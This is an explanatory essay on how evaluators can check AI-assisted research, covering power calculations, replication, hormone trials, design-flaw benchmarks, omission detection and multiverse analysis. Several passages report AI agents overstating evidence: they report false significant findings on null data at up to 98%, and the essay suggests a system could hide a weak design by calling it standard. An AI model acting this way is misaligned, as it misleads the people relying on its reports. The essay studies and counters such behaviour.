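An evaluator who has no log can sometimes measure selection by rerunning the agent. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A valid procedure would report a significant result about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 did so 54% of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol did so 88% of the time, and the highest rate among the four agents was 98%.

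Their remedy is to reset the agent and let it repeat the project on random parts of the data. They also run the originally chosen analysis on each part, to see where its p-value is at least as favourable as the one reported. The selection multiplier λ is the share of favourable parts on which the agent chooses that analysis again, divided by the share of all parts on which it does. If there is no real effect, a p-value of *t* or less has probability *t*, and Bayes' rule gives:

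```
P(p ≤ t | analysis chosen)  =  P(analysis chosen | p ≤ t) × t / P(analysis chosen)  =  λ × t
```

If an agent chooses the analysis on 60% of the favourable parts but only 30% of all parts, the ratio λ is 2, which doubles a reported p-value of 0.03 to 0.06. In simulations, this correction brought the rate of false findings close to 5%. The correction assumes that the agent's choices become stable as the dataset grows and that the user fixed the instructions before seeing any results. If the user kept rewording the request until they liked the answer, replaying the agent won't reveal it.

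Miao and colleagues paid about $1.68 for each agent's analysis, which took roughly 15 minutes. At that price, a hundred replays would cost about $168. The replays could show that the agent overstated the evidence, but not whether the effect exists.

### How much new data is enough?

Suppose two AI systems have true accuracies of p₁ and p₂, and an evaluator tests each on *n* separate cases. The observed difference varies by chance, with a standard error *s*. By the usual 5% standard, the evaluator declares a difference if the observed gap exceeds 1.96*s*. To have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the real difference, that difference must lie a further 0.84*s* above the threshold, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its mean. This gives:

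```
s  =  √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )
|p₁ − p₂|  =  1.96s + 0.84s
n  =  (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²
```

For accuracies of 50% and 51%, *n* is about 7.85 × 0.4999 / 0.0001, or roughly 39,000 cases for each system. Comparing the two systems costs less than $800 at a cent per case, but about $132,000 if each case is a data analysis at $1.68. Halving the difference in accuracy quadruples the number of cases.

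The evaluator can use far fewer cases by giving both systems the same ones, because those that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If the systems' results differ on 10% of cases, the 0.4999 in the calculation becomes about 0.1, and about 7,800 shared cases are enough.

At a robotics competition in November 2026, 50 trials per task were too few to rank the three leading entries reliably. *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning* (Larchenko, 2026) reports that they scored 0.987, 0.986 and 0.987. When the organisers ran all three on the same 1,000 new trials per task, the scores were 0.988, 0.982 and 0.978, which put an entry that had tied for first in third place. Every difference was statistically significant.

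Small samples also exaggerate the effects they detect. With only 1,000 cases for each system and a true difference of one percentage point, the standard error is 2.24 points. The result is significant only if the observed difference exceeds 4.4 points, so every significant result overstates the size of the true difference at least fourfold. About 7% of such comparisons are significant, and about one in nine of those favours the wrong system.

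A critic can use this formula to show that a study was too small to detect a difference of a given size. The calculation takes a minute, but it relies on an assumption about how large the difference is likely to be. The critic normally needs new data to show that the study's conclusion is wrong.

Training an AI model twice can also give different results, because the starting values and the order of the training examples are random. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an AI research agent that reduced a small language model's prediction error from 1.2873 to 1.2716 bits per byte. The result comes from one training run, so nobody can tell how much of the gain is luck. Each run takes about half an hour on one graphics processor, so five runs of each version would take about five hours. Repeating the largest companies' training runs would cost far more.

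Even several runs may not settle a comparison. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) tested whether a debugging assistant helps an agent that builds machine-learning models. In a competition about cirrhosis, where lower scores are better, the average was 0.384 with the assistant and 0.394 without it. But one run without the assistant scored 0.487, and excluding it lowers that group's average to 0.382, slightly better than the average with the assistant. The median still slightly favours the assistant. Readers can work this out in minutes only because the paper lists every run's score.

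### Rare failures

A failure that happens once in a million runs needs a different calculation. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this must be no more than 0.05:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ  =  0.05
n × ln(1 − p)  =  ln 0.05  ≈  −3
n  ≈  3/p        because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small
```

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a one-in-a-million failure, it gives about 3 million runs, or 35 days at one run per second. Conversely, after 1,000 runs without a failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 3/1,000, or 0.3%. Both calculations assume that the test runs resemble real use.

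An evaluator with a record of a failure's exact input and random settings can often reproduce it in a single run. Estimating how often the system fails takes many more runs, since one failure in 3 million runs is compatible with a wide range of failure rates.

### What a replication project costs and yields

In laboratory science, new data can take years. Researchers in the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out in 2013 to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers, and by 2020 they had completed 50 of the experiments. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, attribute much of the difficulty to poor records. None of the 193 experiments was described fully enough to repeat without asking the original authors. For 68% of the experiments, the team could not obtain any data from the original work, and for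 32% the original authors gave no useful help or didn't reply. For four papers, according to *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project*, laboratory work began but stopped without any result.

Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, analysed the completed experiments. Of 97 positive effects that they could test statistically, 43% were again significant in the same direction, compared with about 87% expected if the replications were consistent with the original results. The median effect was 85% smaller than in the original experiments. By a broader standard that combined five criteria and included original findings of no effect, 46% of 112 replications succeeded. Small samples and selective reporting would produce such a drop in effect size, but differences between laboratories may also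 have contributed.

Errington and colleagues stress that a failed replication "does not disconfirm a finding". Suppose an evaluator thinks a finding has an even chance of being real, and a replication has 80% power, the minimum the cancer project planned for. If the effect is real and as large as reported, the replication would fail 20% of the time. If there is no effect, it would fail 97.5% of the time, since chance would produce a significant result in the right direction the other 2.5%. One failure therefore lowers the probability that the finding is real from 50% to 17%, and a second independent failure lowers it to 4%. But if a real effect were only half the reported size, the replication would have just 29% power, and one failure would lower the probability only to 42%.

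A counterexample to a theorem leaves no chance that the theorem is true, but a replication can't settle whether an experimental finding is true. Even a successful replication repeats any bias in the experiment's design, and more data of the same kind can't remove that bias.

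## Which research-design flaws can only a redesigned experiment expose?

Some experiments give the same wrong answer however often researchers repeat them. Imagine that an AI agent analyses school records to find out whether a mathematics revision app raises exam scores. Pupils decided for themselves whether to use the app, and the keener ones did. The app has no effect, but its users would have scored 3 points higher than the other pupils anyway. Any estimate from these records is a sum:

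```
estimate  =  true effect (0)  +  bias (3)  +  chance error
```

More pupils make the chance error smaller but leave the bias as it is. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and each group has *n* pupils, the standard error of the difference is 20 × √(2/*n*):

| Pupils per group | Standard error | Typical estimate, with 95% interval | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
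| 100 | 2.8 | 3 (−2.5 to 8.5) | about 19% |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 3 (2.4 to 3.6) | almost 100% |

A reader would doubt the effect with 100 pupils per group and think it certain with 10,000, although it is equally false in both cases. A second team that studies another city's records will probably seem to confirm it by also finding about 3 points, because keen pupils choose the app there too.

To expose the bias, somebody has to hand out the app by lottery. Keen pupils then split about evenly between the two groups, and with 10,000 pupils per group the estimate will usually lie within 0.6 points of zero. An agent with only the old records can adjust for recorded differences, such as last year's marks, but not for keenness that nobody recorded.

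### Hormone therapy and heart disease

Drugs containing estrogen, often combined with a progestin, relieve the symptoms of menopause. For years they also seemed to protect the heart. The evidence came largely from observational studies, in which researchers record what people choose to do and what happens to them. The Women's Health Initiative (WHI), a large US research programme, planned its hormone trials in 1991 and 1992. By then, many observational studies suggested that users had a 40% to 50% lower risk of coronary heart disease, according to *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (2002). *Estrogen Receptor and Vascular Aging* reports that users in the Nurses' Health Study, one of the largest such studies, had a 45% lower risk of cardiovascular disease.

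The WHI trial randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to a daily pill of estrogen plus progestin or to a placebo. It stopped early, after an average follow-up of 5.2 years, because the breast cancer results had crossed a preset safety limit and the overall risks exceeded the benefits. For every 10,000 women taking the hormones for a year, there were 7 more coronary events, 8 more strokes, 8 more blood clots in the lungs and 8 more invasive breast cancers than on placebo, but 6 fewer colorectal cancers and 5 fewer hip fractures.

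The rate of coronary heart disease was 1.29 times as high with hormones as with placebo, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.63. That interval is not adjusted for the trial's repeated checks on many outcomes, so the evidence that the pill harms the heart is fairly weak. The evidence against the earlier claim of a 40% to 50% reduction is much stronger, because such a reduction would mean a ratio of 0.5 to 0.6, far below the interval.

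Critics have proposed two main flaws in the observational studies. The first is that women who chose hormones may have differed from those who didn't in ways that affect health. *Assessing observational studies of medical treatments* cites one study whose results came close to the trials' after it adjusted for socioeconomic status, and other studies that had never found a lower risk. The second flaw, which *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* calls commonly cited, is that the studies compared periods on hormones with periods off them instead of following women from their first pill. The hormone group can then consist mostly of women who have already taken hormones for years without trouble, so the comparison can miss heart attacks that happen soon after starting.

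An earlier, smaller trial had hinted at this second problem. In that trial, 2,763 women who already had heart disease took either the same pill or a placebo. The pill had no overall benefit and appeared to increase risk during the first year. Some researchers then rechecked their observational data and found an early increase there too, but only among women with existing heart disease. The old data already contained a trace of the flaw, but the researchers looked for it only after seeing the results of a different kind of study.

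The WHI trial took about ten years from design to result. *Economic return from the Women's Health Initiative estrogen plus progestin clinical trial* (2014) puts its cost at $260 million in 2012 dollars, or roughly $15,700 per participant. That study used a simulation to compare what happened after the trial with what would have happened if women had kept taking hormones as before. Fred Hutch's *Weighing value Womens Health Initiative hormone study* (2014) reports a net return of $37.1 billion, about $140 for every dollar spent. An expensive demonstration can therefore be worth far more than it costs, if the simulation is right about which women were better off without hormones.

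Researchers still argue about that. The trial's participants were 63 years old on average, and only a third were in their fifties, whereas women usually start hormones around menopause. According to the timing hypothesis, estrogen protects arteries that are still healthy but not those that have already aged. Experiments on monkeys give it some support. *Risks, Benefits, and Treatment Modalities of Menopausal Hormone Therapy* reports that estrogen reduced artery disease by 50% to 70% in animals that received it as soon as they lost their ovaries, but didn't help those that started after the equivalent of many human years. If the hypothesis is correct, the observational studies may have been roughly right about the hormone users they followed, while the trial measured the effect in a mostly older group.

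The evidence in women is mixed. *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial* describes a trend towards better results among women closer to menopause, both in the main trial and in a parallel one that tested estrogen without progestin. But each subgroup has fewer heart attacks than the whole trial, so chance affects its results more. Two other trials measured changes in arteries rather than heart attacks. ELITE, a trial of 643 women designed to test the hypothesis, found that estrogen slowed the thickening of artery walls in women less than six years past menopause but not in those at least ten years past it, according to *Cardiovascular health and the menopausal woman*. KEEPS, which studied newly menopausal women, found no significant difference in wall thickness or calcium deposits.

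In November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began removing statements about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and dementia from the most prominent warnings on hormone-based menopause drugs. OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025) reported that officials cited studies suggesting few risks for women who start before 60 and within ten years of menopause, while some doctors thought the decision process was flawed. JoAnn Manson of Harvard Medical School welcomed the change but told the Associated Press that the evidence for broad health benefits was less conclusive than the FDA's commissioner had suggested.

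A year later, researchers reported on 52,000 Israeli women, half of them hormone users, followed for an average of 12 years. About 4.4% of users and 4.6% of non-users had a heart attack, stroke or other heart disease, according to HealthDay's *Menopause Hormone Therapy Doesn't Increase Women's Heart Risk, Study Finds* (2026). This is reassuring, but the women had again chosen their own treatment. A trial could remove that doubt by randomly assigning women near menopause to take hormones or not, then counting heart attacks and strokes. At the Israeli rate, it would need to follow roughly 15,000 women for 12 years to have a good chance of detecting a 20% reduction.

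The expensive WHI trial showed that this pill does not cut heart disease by 40% to 50% in women like those in the trial. To conclude that the observational studies were biased, an evaluator must also assume that differences in age and timing don't explain why the results differ.

### Finding the flaw in the plan

It would take much less work to catch a design flaw before anyone runs the experiment. Several benchmarks test whether AI systems can find errors in research papers. SPOT, by Son and colleagues (2025), uses real errors that led to corrections or retractions. FLAWS, by Xi and colleagues (2025), inserts errors that invalidate a paper's claims and asks models to locate them. In *Automatic reviewers fail to detect faulty reasoning in research papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) altered the logic of papers and found that AI-written reviews failed to reflect the change.

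*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) made the task easier by showing models two nearly identical plans. To create each pair, a language model extracted the details of an experiment from a machine-learning paper and wrote them up as a proposal, typically about 1,050 words long. It then planned a flaw and edited a copy to introduce it. The median edit changed only 2% of the text. Automatic checks discarded pairs if a reader couldn't detect the flaw from the text alone or if the wording gave it away. Removing pairs that a panel of models found easy left 1,858, drawn from 981 papers that leading conferences had selected for prominent presentation.

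The flaws fall into eight kinds, which the revision app can illustrate:

| Kind of flaw | How it might spoil a test of the revision app |
|---|---|
| Confounded comparison | Pupils with the app also get an extra weekly lesson |
| Blocked mechanism | The app helps with hard questions, but the exam has only easy ones |
| Measurement mismatch | The claim is about understanding, but the study counts minutes of use |
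| Unfair comparison | The app's makers adapt it to the exam, while a rival app stays as it is |
| Degenerate comparison | Both groups use the same app under different names |
| Unmet theoretical prerequisite | The analysis requires independent answers, but pupils worked in pairs |
| Circular evaluation | The app marks the exam itself |
| Data leakage | The practice questions include the exam questions |

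The most common kind, confounded comparison, accounts for 20.5% of the pairs, and data leakage for only 2.8%. A larger sample would fix none of these flaws. An evaluator who has the materials could demonstrate some of them with little effort, for example by searching the practice questions for exam questions. Others require a new experiment, such as one in which both groups get the extra lesson.

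Each model had to pick the sounder proposal twice, with the two in opposite orders. Claude Opus 5 was right both times on 77.9% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%. Models usually did better when the sound proposal came first, and some older models depended heavily on the order. Opus 4.6 got about 66% of individual choices right but was right in both orders on only 43% of pairs. It could evidently recognise a flaw and still prefer the flawed design when the order changed. When it was right only once, its reasoning for the correct choice had identified the planted flaw 92% of the time, according to another model acting as judge, so most of these correct choices weren't luck.

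An evaluator usually has only one proposal, with no sound version to compare it with. When models scored each proposal separately from 0 to 100, Opus 5 gave the original the higher score in 68.8% of pairs. Guessing would give 50% on this measure, so the drop in performance is larger than the nine-point gap between the two figures suggests. Every model did worse with separate scoring than on individual side-by-side choices, by 4 to 19 percentage points.

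When the models chose a flawed proposal, they often mistook detail or familiarity for quality. One wrote that a tampered design leaked information about the right answers but chose it because the proposal disclosed the leak. Another rated a design as sounder because it followed common practice in its field. Models also repeated a flawed proposal's own justification. An AI system could exploit all of these habits to hide a weak design by describing the weak step precisely and calling it standard.

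On 896 difficult pairs, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when the researchers told them that one proposal contained a flaw, and naming the kind of flaw gave the largest further improvement. Separate written reviews of each proposal also helped, even when the models weren't told that one had a planted flaw. An evaluator may therefore need only a short pointer from a critic, such as "check whether the comparison is fair". But the hints were always true, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a critic names a plausible kind of flaw in a sound proposal, which a mistaken or dishonest critic might well do.

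### When reviewers disagree about the flaw

The benchmark's answers are judgments about design. To check them, Ebadian and colleagues had people with graduate training in machine learning review 210 pairs, one person per pair. Each reviewer first chose the better design without knowing which was the original, then saw the planted flaw and decided whether it was real and important. The researchers estimate from these reviews that 86% of the benchmark's pairs are valid, with a 95% interval from 81% to 91%.

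In their first, blind choice, the reviewers picked the original in only 59% of cases. The sample contained many pairs that strong models had missed, so this figure isn't a fair measure of human ability. The reviewers accepted as valid only 52 of the 79 pairs that the three strongest models in the sampling had all failed. Some apparent AI mistakes are therefore probably mistakes in the benchmark, and Opus 5's error rate on real flaws is likely somewhat below 22%.

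Reviewers rejected 44 pairs as invalid or ambiguous. For most of these, they agreed that the edit changed the experiment but not that the change clearly made the experiment worse. They saw the edit as a legitimate alternative, a trade-off, or a problem whose seriousness depended on information missing from the proposal. One reviewer thought that both versions were valid and that researchers should probably report both.

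One of the tampered proposals left failures out of a win rate. The same model called this a red flag when it read the original first and an ideal solution when it read the original second. Either opinion could be right, depending on what caused the failures. Suppose system A wins 60 of 100 games, loses 10 and crashes in 30, while system B wins 75, loses 25 and never crashes. If crashes count as losses, B leads 75% to 60%. If they don't count, A leads 86% to 75%. Leaving them out is reasonable if a faulty server caused them and misleading if A did. Nobody can tell which from a proposal, because the crashes haven't happened yet.

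Ebadian and colleagues acknowledge that some choices cannot be settled on paper and may require running both designs. If both ways of counting put B ahead, the choice doesn't matter, but if they disagree, as here, the evaluator still needs a reason to trust one of them even after running both, such as a log that shows why A crashed.

### What changes when people carry out the plan

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, measured how much experts' opinions of research ideas change once somebody has tried them. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas for new ways to prompt language models, and preferred those from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to those from human researchers. This time, 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea without knowing where it came from. They spent an average of 103 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Another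 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing the source. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average ratings were:

| | 24 AI ideas: before | After | 19 human ideas: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

After the work was done, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but when each idea is counted once, that difference could be due to chance. Ratings before the work mostly predicted later ratings poorly, and the AI ideas that had most excited reviewers tended to excite them less than others did afterwards.

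Reviewers of the original ideas had often assumed that the method would work. After the experiments, they could see that one AI-designed method did little better than a basic request for empathy. They also noticed weaknesses that someone could have found in the written ideas, such as unusual measures of success or comparisons with only the simplest alternatives. The results seem to have made reviewers look more carefully at the design itself.

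The fall in ratings doesn't measure design flaws alone, because ratings can also fall when a well-designed experiment shows that an idea doesn't work. Carrying out an idea can also introduce a new flaw. Reviewers liked one AI proposal because it promised ratings from native speakers of several languages. To save time and money, the researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead. A reviewer then objected that nobody could tell whether the answers had improved. Six AI ideas lost a human evaluation in this way, but leaving them out didn't change the main result.

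Si and colleagues paid about $2,660 per project ($20 an hour plus a $600 bonus) and about $210 more for reviews. AI agents can now do similar work in hours, but Lee and colleagues found that papers written by agents often conflict with their own code. An evaluator who relies on agents must therefore find out whether a poor result comes from the design or from how the agent carried it out.

### Cheaper tests for bias

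An evaluator can sometimes find evidence of bias without a new experiment, for example by using a negative control, a comparison that should show no effect. A mathematics app shouldn't raise history marks, so if its users also score 3 points higher in history, their advantage in mathematics probably comes from something other than the app. This check takes minutes when the marks are already on file.

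Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, set out two conditions for such a test. The treatment must have no effect on the control outcome, and the same biases must influence both outcomes. Researchers cannot fully verify the second condition. If the app attracts pupils keen on mathematics but indifferent to history, their history marks will look normal and the bias will stay hidden. Researchers also tend to neglect this condition. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers with negative controls, of which only 4.3% gave a reason to expect the biases to match.

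A control that shows no difference can be misleading for other reasons. With 100 pupils per group, a 3-point gap in history would be as hard to detect as the one in mathematics. Two biases can also cancel each other out. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, add that a tiny bias in the control can accompany a large one in the main result. But a gap in history might also come from something that affects only history, such as a generous teacher. A negative control can therefore support an allegation of bias only if the evaluator accepts that the two comparisons are alike.

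With many negative controls, researchers can estimate how large the bias usually is. Schuemie and colleagues developed a method that compares a result with the estimates for treatments or outcomes that should show no effect, instead of comparing it with zero. In simplified form:

```
z  =  (estimate − average bias) / √(standard error² + spread of bias²)
```

For the app with 10,000 pupils per group, the ordinary calculation gives *z* = 3 / 0.28, or about 10.6, which looks conclusive. If 40 outcomes the app can't affect, converted to the same scale, show an average bias of 2.5 points with a standard deviation of 1 point, the corrected value is 0.5 / √(0.28² + 1²), or about 0.5, which is unremarkable. The correction depends on the 40 outcomes being a fair sample of the biases in the mathematics result. It also makes real effects easier to miss.

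Negative controls are poor at detecting flaws that hide a real effect. To detect these flaws, an evaluator can plant a known effect and see whether the study finds it. In medical records, researchers can double the number of cases of an unrelated disease among people who took a drug, then check whether their analysis reports a doubled risk. In the school example, an evaluator could add 5 points to every app user's history mark. If the gap between users and non-users is then 8 points instead of 5, the analysis is biased by 3 points.

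This test misses errors made before the evaluator plants the effect. Suppose there are as many app users as non-users, and the records put 20% of each in the wrong group. A real 5-point effect would then appear as only 3 points, because each group contains pupils who belong in the other. But if the evaluator adds 5 points to the score of everyone the records list as a user, the analysis will recover all 5. To catch the error, the evaluator would have to plant the effect in the classroom, for example by giving some pupils a form of tutoring already known to work. If the study failed to detect the effect of that tutoring, it couldn't be trusted to show that the app is useless.

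A third option is to run small versions of both designs. A pilot quickly reveals some gross flaws. For example, if ten pupils without the app all get full marks, the exam is too easy to show any benefit. Detecting subtler biases takes more pupils. If the agent already has records for 10,000 pupils per group, a lottery with about 750 per group would have an 80% chance of revealing the 3-point bias, but one with 100 per group would usually be inconclusive.

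The two designs should also involve the same kind of people, or a difference between their results could be ambiguous in the same way as the hormone results. Bolland, Grey and colleagues (2015) did this with existing data in *Concordance of Results from Randomized and Observational Analyses within the Same Study*. They used another WHI trial, in which 36,282 women received calcium and vitamin D or a placebo but could also take their own supplements. This let them compare calcium and vitamin D with placebo among women who took no supplements of their own, and separately compare women in the placebo group who chose to take supplements with those who didn't.

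Pilots are least useful when the outcome is rare or slow to appear. The hormone trial recorded about 33 coronary events per 10,000 women per year, so a one-year pilot with 200 women would probably record none or one. Researchers can get an earlier answer by measuring the thickness of artery walls, as ELITE did, but the evaluator must then accept that thinner walls mean fewer heart attacks.

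## How can it be shown that something was left out?

A critic of a research design can point to the faulty step in the plan, but an omission leaves no text to point to. Suppose a town asks an AI system how to protect its centre from floods. The system's report compares two options over 50 years:

| Option | Cost | Damage avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher river wall | £12 million | £20 million | £8 million |
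| Pumping station | £9 million | £15 million | £6 million |

The report recommends the wall, and every figure in it is correct. But it never mentions a third option, letting the river spill onto meadows upstream. That would cost £4 million and avoid £14 million of damage, a net benefit of £10 million, which is more than either of the other options. A critic who notices this can make as many as three claims.

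**The report leaves out the meadows.** Once the critic has named them, an evaluator can check this claim in a few minutes by searching the report for "meadows" and for other names, such as "upstream storage". But the claim shows very little on its own, because every report leaves out countless things, and a critic who wants to waste the evaluator's time can keep naming them.

**Including the meadows changes the recommendation.** To show this, somebody has to analyse the meadows using the same flood model and prices as for the wall. That might take an AI agent an hour if the town has the model, but could require an engineering survey if it doesn't. The answer may also depend on an assumption, such as the price of the farmers' land. The meadows are better by only £2 million, so the wall becomes the better option again if the farmers want £3 million more than the critic expects.

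One more good option, such as a lower wall combined with the meadows, would refute the claim that nothing else is missing, but no finite search can prove that claim. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why. If a reviewer could ask an infallible oracle whether any particular option belongs in the report, asking about each option already there would reveal every one that doesn't belong. But unless the reviewer asked about every possible option, the answers would fit both a complete report and one missing an option that nobody has named.

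The reviewer can avoid this problem if something else sets the full list of required topics. If a regulation prescribes twelve topics, the reviewer can check for each one, but this shows only that the report satisfies the regulation. None of these checks depends on whether the AI system overlooked the meadows or concealed them.

Lawyers face the same difficulty. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that a reader can look up a fabricated citation in a database, but nothing in a legal draft shows that it omits a binding precedent. The only way to find the omission is to redo the research.

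### Why omissions are hard to notice

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 language models a text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers deleted, and asked what was missing. The 4,302 tasks used poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The score, F1, is high only if a model finds most of the deleted items and names few that are still there. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, averaged 71.2%, and no model scored above 40% on code. Three of the models also tried to spot inserted lines, and scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code.

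Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is how these models process text. A model draws on some pieces of the text more than others, and a deleted line leaves no piece to draw on. When they put the words "missing line" in each gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on code rose from 35.7% to 64.9%. This fits their explanation, but marking where to look would probably help for other reasons too.

The models date from early 2025 or before, and an agent that can run programs could now solve these tasks by comparing the two texts automatically. But the town has no complete original to compare with its report.

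*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tests a more realistic case. Some doctors use AI systems that draft medical notes from recorded consultations. The researchers took accurate notes and either removed one fact, such as an allergy, or added or altered one. AI judges then scored each note against the transcript. Across eight versions of the judge, the flawed note scored lower than the accurate one in 79% to 94% of pairs when it contained a false or altered statement, but in only 50% to 63% when it lacked a fact. Guessing would give 50%. Rewording the instructions, taking several votes and optimising the prompt automatically did not produce a usable detector.

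Detection improved when the AI system first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. One version, in which the system makes the list without seeing the note, flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of complete notes. Another version, which does both steps in one longer piece of reasoning, flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of complete notes, so it still missed almost two-thirds of the omissions. The eight original judges had to answer without reasoning first, so part of the improvement may come from the extra reasoning.

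This method replaces the question "is anything missing?" with many questions about specific facts, which are much easier to check. It works because the transcript supplies those facts. But if the doctor forgot to ask about allergies, the transcript won't mention them, and the check will pass.

Chen and colleagues found a similar imbalance when models reviewed lists of synonyms. Two smaller models caught 71% to 86% of the wrong words the researchers added, but only 10% to 15% of the correct words they removed. A larger model recovered 37.5% of the missing words, but also proposed more than five unjustified additions for each complete list.

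Omissions are much easier to avoid when a simple rule defines the list. There is no such rule for all the ways to protect a town from floods. Chen and colleagues tested tasks that do have one, such as picking out every word with a double letter from a list of 15. GPT-5.1's F1 score rose from 67% to 98% when it could reason first. Smaller models that wrote the rule as a short program for a computer to run scored 98% or more.

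### Running the alternatives

A report can also leave out other ways of analysing the same data. Multiverse analysis is a method for finding out whether they matter:

1. List the decisions in the analysis and the defensible options for each.
2. Run every combination of options.
3. Report the spread of results, including how many combinations support the conclusion and which decisions change it.

In the flood report, three ways of discounting future benefits, two rainfall forecasts and two methods of valuing damaged homes would give 12 combinations. If the wall beats the pumping station in all 12, these choices don't change which option is better. If the wall is better only under the wetter forecast, the town knows to examine the rainfall assumption.

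Researchers have also studied the spread by having many people analyse the same data. In 2018 Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. In 2020 Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same set of brain scans and nine hypotheses to test. No two teams analysed the scans in exactly the same way, and they often disagreed about the results. Such studies take a lot of work. One in finance, by Menkveld and colleagues (2024), took 343 researchers a combined 27 years.

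AI agents have made this much easier. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran AI analysts 4,946 times on three datasets, including the one about referees. An AI auditor accepted 3,303 of the analyses as valid, and even these often disagreed. On a question about television news and political views, some valid analyses found a positive effect and others a negative one. The share of analyses that supported a hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher when the instructions encouraged the analyst to look for support than when they described the hypothesis as implausible. This makes selective reporting easy.

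Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, repeated the finance study with 150 agents for $1,558 in about 25 hours. One question was whether the trading volume of a large investment fund had grown. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6% a year. Both measures are reasonable, so readers of a report that used only one would not see the disagreement.

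Because many of the agents made the same choices, Gao and Xiao then built a system that lists the choices once. One agent reproduces a published result, and a second lists alternative options, typically more than a hundred per paper. A third rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid and chooses the significance test before anyone has seen the new results. A fourth runs the combinations, and a fifth checks the fourth's code. The median cost was $56 per paper, for about three hours of agent time.

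They applied the system to ten published studies, whose identities they kept confidential. Here are four of them:

| Study | Combinations | Effect in the published direction | Also statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% |
| J | 192 | 93% | 47% |

The direction of study A's effect never changed, but the typical estimate was about half the published size. Study C's result lost significance mainly because a policy applied to whole areas, while the original analysis treated smaller units within them as separate evidence. In five of the ten papers, the paper's own data contradicted an assurance in the published text about a particular analytical choice or check.

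These percentages don't measure how likely a finding is to be true. Study J has the highest share of significant results in the table, but 90 of its 91 significant combinations showed an "effect" before the treatment, so they failed a negative control. Similar combinations are also counted separately, so a long list of minor variations can dominate the total.

A critic can now show with little effort that a result depends on a choice the paper never discusses, if the data are available and the evaluator accepts the alternative choice as reasonable. Whether an alternative is reasonable can be contentious. When a model from another company repeated the whole procedure, it reached the same overall verdict on only six of the ten studies. Three of the four disagreements came from the choice of significance test.

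### Gaps in the list of alternatives

The fourth disagreement, over a paper that Gao and Xiao call study I, came from an omission in the list. The original system had adjusted every combination for a difference in trends between the groups, and 10% of the results remained significant. The second model did not include this adjustment, and 46% of its results were significant. A multiverse analysis can therefore make a weak result look robust if it leaves out the option that would have shown the weakness.

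Using many agents doesn't solve this problem if they all make the same choices. In the finance experiment, 58% of the human teams had measured relative changes from one period to the next, but all 150 agents fitted a straight-line trend instead. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that the wording of the instructions may have encouraged this choice. But on one question, every agent that used Claude Opus chose the same type of measure, while 87% of those that used Claude Sonnet chose a different one. Adding more copies of either model would have revealed little about the alternatives.

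Agents can also agree because they copy one another. After Gao and Xiao showed agents the five top-rated reports, 87% of those that had measured volume in dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had measured it in shares switched to dollars. Neither group had any analytical reason to switch.

Other studies also suggest such lists are incomplete. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) cites an analysis in which about a third of 1,120 choices made by AI analysts did not fit the researchers' predefined categories. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) ran its procedure once per paper and acknowledges that different agents might have produced a different list.

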